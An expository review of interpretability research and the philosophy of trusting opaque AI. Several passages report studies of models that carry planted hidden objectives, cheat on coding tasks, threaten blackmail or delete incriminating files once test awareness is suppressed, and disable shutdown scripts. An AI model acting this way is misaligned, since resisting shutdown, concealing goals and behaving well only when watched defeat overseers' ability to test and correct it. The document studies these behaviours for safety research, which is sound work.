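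Researchers use the penalty as a proxy for the number of active features, but it also makes the measured strengths too low. Suppose $x$ consists of a single feature at strength $a$. Training then minimises $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, and the best value is $z=a-\lambda/2$. Each feature's measured strength is therefore too low by $\lambda/2$, and a feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ is set to zero. Newer designs avoid this problem by keeping a fixed number of the largest values, or by learning a separate threshold for each feature.

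The penalty also causes a second distortion, called absorption. Suppose a model represents the word "short" by two directions at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself, each at strength 1. An autoencoder that uses a feature for each incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. It could instead learn one feature that points midway between them, with value $\sqrt2$, and reconstruct the activations equally well with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Because training minimizes the penalty, it favors the single feature. The "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on "short", and anyone using it as a detector will miss cases without any sign of why.

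Features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. A feature that responds to "bank" may split in a larger autoencoder into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is an improvement, but it may also split into detectors for particular spellings. The method doesn't determine which size is right, so the number of features it finds isn't a count of the concepts in the model.

Chance also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. Rare features are less likely to recur than common, clear ones, which is a problem for safety work because the feature of interest may well be rare.

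A network with random weights still turns different words into different lists of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to a certain word or type of text. This helps explain the finding about random networks that Méloux and colleagues used as a warning. A readable feature may reflect the structure of the text rather than anything the model learned. To rule that out, researchers need to compare their results with those from a random network, or change the feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

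When researchers know what they are looking for, simpler tools have tended to work better. Barez and colleagues cite work in which probes detected concepts better than autoencoders did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result in 2025, when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training examples. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar kinds, and the team made autoencoders a lower priority. It had hoped these probes would do better, since a detector built from the model's own concepts ought to generalise better than one fitted to a particular dataset.

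That result counts heavily against using autoencoders as detectors, but less against using them to discover things nobody thought to label, which a probe cannot do. Work on autoencoders continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new variant in June.

### Tracing the steps from Dallas to Austin

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. In March 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, published a method for connecting them. They used a relative of the autoencoder called a transcoder. Where an autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from themselves, a transcoder looks at what goes into a layer's neurons and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the neurons' work. In their version a feature reads at one layer and can write to that layer and all the later ones. If $a^{k}$ holds the feature values at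 layer $k$, the predicted output of the neurons at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W_d^{\,k\to\ell}a^{k}.$$

Replacing all the neurons with these features produces a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer model, the largest version had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, which made it fairly hard. Even so, a replacement model that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

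The researchers therefore correct it for each prompt they study. They add error terms, which are the differences between what the neurons produced and what the features predicted, and they freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

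With attention frozen, a source feature with value $a_s$ contributes $a_s w_{s\to t}$ to a target feature, where $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection, and the contributions add up to the target's input. An attribution graph shows these influences as arrows between features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the ones that matter least, which typically cuts the number of features tenfold and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph often still has tens of thousands of arrows. People then group features with similar meanings by hand.

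*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. In the graph for the prompt about the state containing Dallas, a group of features for Dallas activated a group for Texas, and the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital groups together activated features that promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined two-step reasoning with something closer to a memorised association.

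The graph describes a stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing each group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas features weakened, the capital group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model produced words that were not capitals.

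The researchers made the model answer "Sacramento" by replacing its Texas features with California features, which they had found by tracing a separate prompt about Oakland. They did similar swaps with other places. For places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into a computation about states.

These tests are good evidence, though some results are stronger evidence than others. The researchers hold the early layers fixed when they intervene, so a few of the predicted effects on other features will appear whatever the model does. They regard changes in the model's output, such as the change to "Sacramento", as the most important evidence.

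Tracing also showed that the model sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line, which the researchers had not expected. When the first line of a poem ended in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems, they can't tell whether the model didn't plan or the tool missed the planning.

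Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. The estimate is the researchers' judgement about prompts they chose, not a measurement on a random sample of what users ask.

Much of what the graph leaves out is in the error terms, which have no readable meaning and no incoming arrows. If the step from Dallas to Texas had taken place there, the graph would have shown support for "Austin" with no traceable source. The graph also treats attention patterns as frozen, so it shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they traced how a model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group"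 after being given the N. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it acted mainly by directing attention to the other words.

The computation needed for training is a further limit. Each feature can write to every later layer, so the size of the transcoder grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Barez and colleagues put the time to train one for Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google, at about 3,800 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A large company can afford that, but the same method becomes much more expensive for its biggest models.

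### The J-space

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a method that gives up on listing all of a model's features and looks only for those the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. Suppose someone nudges the activations $h_\ell$ at some layer. Calculus gives the rate at which the final layer's activations would change in response, at that word and at every later one. Mathematicians call the table of these rates a Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over word positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix for each layer,

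$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Researchers multiply a layer's activations by $J_\ell$, then apply the step that normally converts final activations into word scores. This gives a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging is important because it separates a general tendency to produce "spider" from whatever the model is about to produce in one particular sentence.

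Each word in the vocabulary thus has a direction at each layer, and only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that a combination of a few such directions can produce. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, so most of the model's internal activity lies outside it.

One test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, similar swaps put the predicted answer first in 54% of trials on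 Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

This result would mean less if any direction related to spiders worked equally well. To check, Gurnee and colleagues built another direction for each hidden step by averaging activations over many prompts that imply it, then split that direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space held only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, against 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from altering the J-space later in the model, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of trials. So a small part of the activations accounts for most of the effect in these tasks, and a method that aims to reproduce as much variance as possible could easily miss it.

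Another experiment shows that information can be readable inside a model even when the model isn't using it for the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe for the language would have given the same result in both cases, because "Spanish" was equally readable in each.

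The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every word. In the most severe version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to near zero, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements barely fell. They compare these results to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain broadcasts a small selection of information to many separate processes. They take no position on whether the model has experiences, and the tests do not depend on the comparison.

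In the most interesting case for safety, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the model never resorted to blackmail in this scenario, but that the directions for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. When researchers suppressed these and similar directions, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour therefore probably depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. Suppressing the directions may also have had other effects, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would act in a real office.

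The lens has gaps that matter for this use. It has labels only for concepts that are a single token in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It ranks words but doesn't show how they fit together, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be near the top with no sign that eight is the number of legs. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and they can read almost nothing in roughly the first third of the layers. Swaps involving number words often failed, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other form. An auditor who finds no suspicious word has learned little about what the model was doing in the other 90% of its activations.

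### Searching for a planted goal

In most of these studies, the researchers knew at least roughly what they hoped to find. Samuel Marks and colleagues set up a fairer test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to believe that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to satisfy these biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams had to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing its goal.

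Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. The result shows that access matters, but it doesn't isolate the value of examining the model's internals, because the three successful teams could also search documents that had taught the model about the biases. The comparison is also very small, since only one team had restricted access.

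Lindsey and colleagues later traced circuits in the same model. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for the biases of reward models contributed only weakly to this answer. Most of the support came from features for ordinary cooking that had become directly linked to chocolate, as if training had built in the habit separately from the goal. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the model answered "vegetables". The bias features were also active in every conversation with a user, including those unrelated to the biases.

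The J-space study also used this model. When the model began replying to ordinary questions, such as a multiplication, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words. Neither appeared in a version of the model without the goal. An older technique that skips the averaged Jacobian found neither word. The contrast between the two versions is strong, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know this would have had to notice them among words that always appear, such as "chat" and "assistant".

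The results from a second model in the study need more cautious interpretation. This model was first trained on synthetic documents about cheating on programming tasks, and then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were active when it began to answer harmless coding requests, but they were already active after training on the documents alone, before it learned to cheat. Anthropic describes the words as evidence of a malicious goal. They could also be active because the model had read a great deal about deceptive programmers, and the word list is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

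Both models were deliberately trained to have their faults, partly on texts that describe those faults in plain English. A goal that arises by accident might have no ready words to describe it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk. They say there is a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety, and that finding nothing should be only modestly reassuring.

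### Building models that are easier to read

Another approach is to train a model whose internals are simple enough to follow, such as a weight-sparse transformer, in which most of the weights are exactly zero. As Barez and colleagues describe, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained such models by starting with a dense network. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in the sparsest models fewer than 1% remained.

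A neuron in such a network receives input from only a few others, so a researcher can follow its connections by hand. The circuits for particular tasks became much smaller. Gao and colleagues checked them by fixing neurons at their average values, and found the circuits necessary and sufficient for the tasks. This approach explains the model itself, without a replacement model or error terms.

At a given size, a sparser model is easier to explain but worse at its tasks. A larger sparse model can match a smaller one's performance with simpler circuits, but training sparse models takes much more computing power than ordinary training. Researchers have also struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Commercial models have billions or more, so at present the method is useful for studying how small networks compute rather than for building a competitor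 to Claude or ChatGPT.

A lighter version makes only the attention steps sparse. Researchers can train a finished language model a little further so that each attention step draws on a few words instead of nearly all of them. Performance stays close to the original, and attribution graphs become simpler. This version looks more practical, though it leaves the neurons as they were.

Constraints of this kind can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. An earlier design made the neurons in a layer compete, so that strongly active neurons suppressed the rest. This made more neurons readable, but the suppressed ones still carried many mixed features at low strength, and a later step that rescales activations could amplify them again. A researcher who looked only at the strong activations would have thought the model was simpler than it was.

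### How much of a model anyone has explained

Researchers have no agreed figure for the share of a frontier model's computation that they have explained. The percentages in the literature can't be added up because they measure different things. The 50% from circuit tracing is the share of next words that matched in a small model. The quarter is the share of prompts that left the researchers satisfied. The 60% to 80% typical of circuits is the share of variation explained in one chosen behaviour. Hilton's figure of less than 0.01% is an expert's impression rather than a measurement.

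A natural candidate is the share of performance that survives when an explanation replaces part of the model. Researchers compare the loss with the reconstructed activations to the loss with that part disabled:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{disabled}}-L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{disabled}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10 with the part disabled. The share recovered is (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2), or 95%, which is high mainly because disabling the part raises the loss so much. But the remaining increase of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct next word, on average, only about two thirds of its former probability, which is a large drop in ability.

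Variance is no better as a measure, as the J-space shows, and neither is a count of labelled neurons or features. Barez and colleagues propose judging every explanation on five criteria: whether it identifies the right components, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it still holds when the random seed or wording changes, whether its causal claims are correct, and whether people can use it. They admit that the thresholds are arbitrary and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies.

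A percentage could be useful if researchers specified the behaviour, the range of inputs and the size of error they would tolerate. They can do this for verb endings or state capitals. For a model that writes software for hours at a time, they would first have to list the behaviours that count, and the list would leave out any that nobody has noticed yet.

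## How much understanding safe use requires

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and nobody is sure why it helps. Experience with patients showed that both drugs worked. If developers could show that a language model is equally dependable, their limited knowledge of its internals might matter much less.

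### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Some ethicists argue that insisting on explanations can harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Researchers also hoped vitamins would prevent cancer, but they stopped one trial early after people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

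The same reasoning supports the use of opaque AI systems in medicine. It assumes that too little is known about what causes disease for explanations to be a safe guide, and that trials can measure how accurate a system is. If so, a hospital that picks a less accurate system because its staff can understand how it works will lose patients it could have saved. The argument also requires regulators to approve an opaque system only for tasks on which someone has tested it against the usual care, just as they approve a drug for particular illnesses.

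A well-known case shows why the condition matters. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and change it. Defenders of opaque systems reply that the network predicted deaths accurately, and that the mistake would have been to use its predictions to decide who could go home.

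That reply works for a tool with one job, such as reading one kind of scan. It is much weaker for a chatbot, which may get questions about anything from tax law to chest pain. Nobody can list all its tasks, let alone run a trial for each. Developers also replace their models every few months, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial.

### Reliability as a reason for trust

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, make the argument more general. They discuss computer simulations, which go through far more steps than a person could check. Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, they call a process essentially opaque if no one, given the limits of human memory and lifespan, could know all the steps that justify its result. Most simulations are opaque by this definition, and so is every large language model. If trust required checking each step, scientists would have to give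 up most of their simulations.

Their alternative is computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true results rather than false ones. The person also needs grounds for thinking the process reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of such grounds:

- verification and validation, which check that the program computes its mathematical model correctly and that the results match measurements
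- robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own

Each source has to be reliable too, and they admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. Durán's later *Beyond Transparency* extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general.

Language models meet these requirements only in part. Engineers can verify that the software multiplies and adds correctly, but they can't verify the weights, because no equation specifies a good answer to a medical question. They can validate a model on questions with known answers. Agreement between several models is evidence that an answer is right only if the models don't make the same mistakes, and a new model has only a short record of success. A company could therefore have good grounds to trust a model to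 sort invoices, but much weaker grounds to trust it to run the company's network unsupervised.

Reliability is also an average, and some errors matter far more than others. A face-recognition system that nearly always identifies the right suspect is reliable by this definition, even if one of its rare errors sends an innocent person to prison.

### Models that people can follow from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people don't have to choose between accuracy and understanding. She wants people who make high-stakes decisions to use models they can understand from the start, instead of opaque models with explanations added later.

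Her first premise is that opaque models are often no more accurate than transparent ones. This applies mainly to structured data, meaning tables whose columns represent something meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes does equally well. Having so many inputs also makes mistakes likely. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, the chance of at least one error on a 130-entry form is $1-0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more by examining the results, which exposed data problems it could then correct.

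The second premise is that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful. If it matched the model everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its users may not know when. Even when an explanation predicts the model's output correctly, it may use factors the model doesn't. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data Rudin discusses, so a formula based on race could predict COMPAS scores fairly well even if COMPAS never used race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica wrongly treated such a formula as evidence of how COMPAS worked when it accused the system of bias.

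The first premise does not hold for the main uses of large language models. Text does not come arranged in columns, and nobody has built a transparent model that writes software as well as Claude or ChatGPT does. But the premise holds for some decisions that people now hand to chatbots, such as which patients with chest pain a clinic should fast-track.

The second premise also applies to attribution graphs, because they describe a stand-in for the model. Researchers therefore need to test the graphs on the model itself, as Anthropic did with the Dallas prompt.

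The case for opaque systems depends on a well-defined task, and Rudin's case against them depends on a transparent alternative. A language model that does open-ended work has neither, so developers have to rely on general testing, which also has limits.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. The chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

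$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses, a developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure. Running that many tests may be possible for short questions that a computer can mark, but not for tasks that take a model hours and need an expert to assess.

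The bound also assumes that each test provides new information. Suppose the 3,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios in 30 wordings each, and the model reacts to a scenario the same way however it is worded. Then there are effectively only 100 tests, and the bound rises to about 3%. If the graders also miss half of the failures, the bound doubles.

Above all, the tests have to resemble real use. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter users to an extreme degree and encourage impulsive actions. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem became apparent only when users reported it. Some expert testers had felt the model was "off" but had no tool to turn this impression into a specific finding. More tests of the same kind would probably not have helped.

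### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a pill in a drug trial, a language model can often detect from a prompt that it is probably being tested, and it may then behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It makes test results an unreliable guide to behavior in real use, and running more tests does not fix the problem.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to measure the effect. Researchers found directions in the model's activations that represent being in a test or a fictional situation, and steered the model away from them while it ran. They took some directions from a sparse autoencoder and others from pairs of contrasting sentences. In one pair, the first sentence said the assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second said it was talking to a user. The main test had 100 scenarios designed to get the model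 to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Earlier model, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
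| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

By the formula above, zero failures in 100 tests would normally mean the failure rate is below about 3%. The highest rate under suppression was 8–9%, nearly three times that. But this rate came from the most effective directions, and picking the highest of several results exaggerates the effect. Most directions produced rates between 1% and 5%, or nothing.

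The researchers also steered the model along ten random directions, at the same strength as those from the autoencoder. This reduced its talk of being tested by less and never caused a misaligned action, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the result. Other explanations remain possible. The non-random directions may have contained something related to ethics as well as to testing, although the sentences in the pairs didn't mention good or bad behaviour. Steering may also have made the model reason less well. In one scenario it deleted the incriminating files without writing any reasoning about doing so, which is unusual even when a model misbehaves without steering.

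Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness probably explains some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement during training, and that the model also got better in ways unrelated to awareness. This seems the fairest reading, but nobody can say how large each part is. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) goes too far in concluding that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. Even with its awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than Sonnet 4, whose awareness the researchers had left alone. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, points out that the new model also improved in tests that it could not have told apart from real use. However, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to suppression and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Sonnet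 4.5 independently, could not rule out that awareness was partly responsible for the model's low rates of deception.

The effect varies between models. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment on an open model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested left its measured bias towards self-preservation almost unchanged, but strengthening that awareness reduced the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. The model apparently behaves better when it suspects a test, but seldom suspected one in this experiment.

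Developers can't rely on a model's answers to reveal whether it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models. A probe reading activations at the best layer could tell a question in an honesty benchmark from a real chat more than 70% of the time when given one of each (guessing would get 50%). Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark questions contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the probe's readings did little to predict which answers would contain one. Benchmark questions differ from real chats in style and subject, so the probe may partly have picked up on those differences. But when the researchers shifted activations in four of the models along the probe's direction, towards the test side, the models generally talked more about being tested. This suggests that the direction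 is related to awareness of being tested.

Some evaluators have already stopped trusting tests that models recognise as tests. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in situations where it might commit blackmail or attempt murder, but withheld the full results. The tests were many variants of only three scenarios, and the model often said that it recognised them. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model talked so often about being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

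### Useful parts or complete mechanisms

The Sonnet 4.5 researchers learned something important about a model they understood very incompletely. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind sees this as an example of how interpretability should work. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, was disappointed by the progress, and now pursues what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable proxy task on today's models, and try the simplest methods first. The team notes that the best method for Sonnet 4.5 was a direction derived from a single pair of prompts, despite years of work on sparse autoencoders.

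Sometimes the simplest way to understand a model's behaviour is to read its written reasoning, without looking inside the model. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers found confusion in the model's reasoning about which of two instructions took priority. When they told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied.

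In the same month, Leo Gao defended the older aim of trying to understand neural networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives Gao's personal view rather than OpenAI's, offers two reasons. First, different hypotheses about a model, such as that it is scheming or merely confused, can predict the same behaviour, and understanding the mechanism could show which is right. Second, someone who knows why a safety measure works can better predict when it will fail. Gao compares the alternative to fixing broken software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away.

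A footnote from Google DeepMind supports the second point. After Google DeepMind's Gemini experiment, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority. Nanda's team could only guess at the reason, because the models are closed. The explanation that was good enough for Gemini did not apply to these models.

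Gao's difficulty is that complete understanding remains very distant. By the strictest measures Gao knows of, every existing method still scores zero. The methods have improved, however. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in small models it trained to be sparse.

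A partial explanation of a model can't rule out harmful behaviour in the part it leaves out, and people often use this point to defend the ambitious aim. In the discussion below the essay, one reader used it against Gao. The reader argued that to be certain of any answer about a model, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which would require knowing the whole model in detail, and no one can do that. Another reader defended the aim more modestly, suggesting that deeper explanations might let developers correct the cause of a fault, and might be harder for a model to evade if developers also trained it to look safe to their detectors.

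The pragmatic side can fairly reply to the demand for certainty that no other method provides it either. Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Nanda reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead and that no single approach will guarantee alignment. Critics see this as giving up. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. Pragmatic methods are the only ones available to a company that must decide next month whether to release a model, but that is no reason to stop funding the longer-term research.

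The disagreement is mainly about where dangerous behaviour is likely to be found. Google DeepMind describes networks as having some legible structure, which contains the main causes of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Nanda's team is prepared to leave much of the tail unexplained. Partial methods have a fair chance of finding a serious fault if such faults usually involve the legible structure, but they may give no warning of one that sits in the tail and becomes active only in rare situations.

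### False confidence

A partial explanation can do harm if people mistake it for a complete one. Rudin gives an example from image recognition, where researchers often highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a network's answer. For one picture of a dog, the highlights that supported "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as those that supported "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first set would probably conclude that the network had recognised the dog for sensible reasons. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, warn that false but convincing explanations lead to unsupported confidence in AI. Barez and colleagues list the same danger among the risks of interpretability research.

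The size of the danger depends on how many faults a method misses. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and an audit of its internals would detect 60% of such faults and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

$$\frac{0.05\times0.4}{0.05\times0.4+0.95}\approx 2.1\%.$$

That reduction is useful, but developers usually measure detection rates on faults they planted, which may be easier to find than accidental ones. If the audit would detect only 10% of accidental faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 5% to about 4.5%. A company that would have held the model back at 5%, but releases it because it believes the chance is now 2%, is taking a risk it would have avoided without the audit.

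## Reliance, dependence and the loss of human understanding

A company that releases a model after a partial audit relies on that model, and so does a customer who uses its answers without checking all of them. Such reliance is common and often sensible. It becomes dependence when people can no longer stop relying on the system without unacceptable harm. People who can still do the work some other way can recover from a fault they don't understand, as long as they notice it. People who depend on the system need someone or something to repair it, so it matters much more whether anyone understands it.

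### A calculator, an autopilot and a codebase

A shopkeeper who adds up the day's takings on a calculator relies on it, but could use pencil and paper or buy another if it broke, and would probably notice a total ten times too large. A bank that works out interest on millions of accounts depends on calculating machines, though not on any particular make, because it could not go back to pencil and paper at an acceptable cost. Whether someone depends on a device therefore has as much to do with the amount of work and the available substitutes as with the device.

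Being able to switch off an autopilot helps only if the pilot can still fly by hand and can tell what is going wrong. The law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, discusses a related failure in the Boeing 737 Max. Its new engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down automatically, and expected pilots to know what to do if the software acted on false sensor readings. Two of the aircraft crashed. An airline whose pilots regularly fly by hand only relies on its autopilots, but it would become dependent on them if the pilots lost that skill, even with the same equipment.

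Suppose an AI agent has written and modified a company's billing software for a year, and nobody on the staff can change it safely. The staff could learn the code, since it is ordinary text. But if the agent added 10,000 lines a week and the staff had time to study only 4,000, then 312,000 lines would be unread after a year. Studying them would take another 78 weeks, even if the agent added nothing more, and the company would have to keep sending out bills during that time. The company could switch to a competitor's agent, so it may not depend on one supplier, but it does depend on having some AI agent.

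Banks got into a similar position without AI. Zittrain notes that their core systems still run on COBOL, a language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach, and that replacing such systems has cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The banks took decades to reach that point, but a team with a coding agent could do so much faster.

### Intellectual debt

People accumulate what Zittrain calls intellectual debt when they use answers before anyone can explain why they work. Medicine has often done this, as with aspirin and lithium. The mechanism of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is unknown, according to its leaflet. Zittrain thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for that reason. But he worries that machine learning is extending this practice to a great many fields, and that systems built on unexplained answers will interact.

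His simplest example of interaction comes from Amazon, where in 2011 two sellers were asking $1.7 million and $2.1 million for the same used book about flies. Each day the first seller's price was 99.83% of the second's, and the second's was 127.059% of the first's. One round of adjustments therefore multiplied both prices by

$$0.9983\times1.27059\approx1.268.$$

At that rate a $50 book passes $1.7 million after 44 rounds. Each seller's rule made sense by itself. The first seller apparently wanted to be the cheapest. The second probably had no copy, and charged enough to buy the first seller's copy and resell it at a profit.

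The example supports only half of Zittrain's claim. It shows that sensible rules can produce absurd results together, but neither rule was opaque, and the biologist Michael Eisen worked out both from a few days of prices. A comparison with drugs better supports the claim that missing explanations add to the danger. Among $n$ drugs there are $2^n-n-1$ combinations of two or more, which is 1,013 for ten drugs and more than a million for twenty. Nobody can test them all, so doctors have to predict which are harmful, and they can do that much better if they know how each drug works. The same is true of AI systems that act on each other's outputs.

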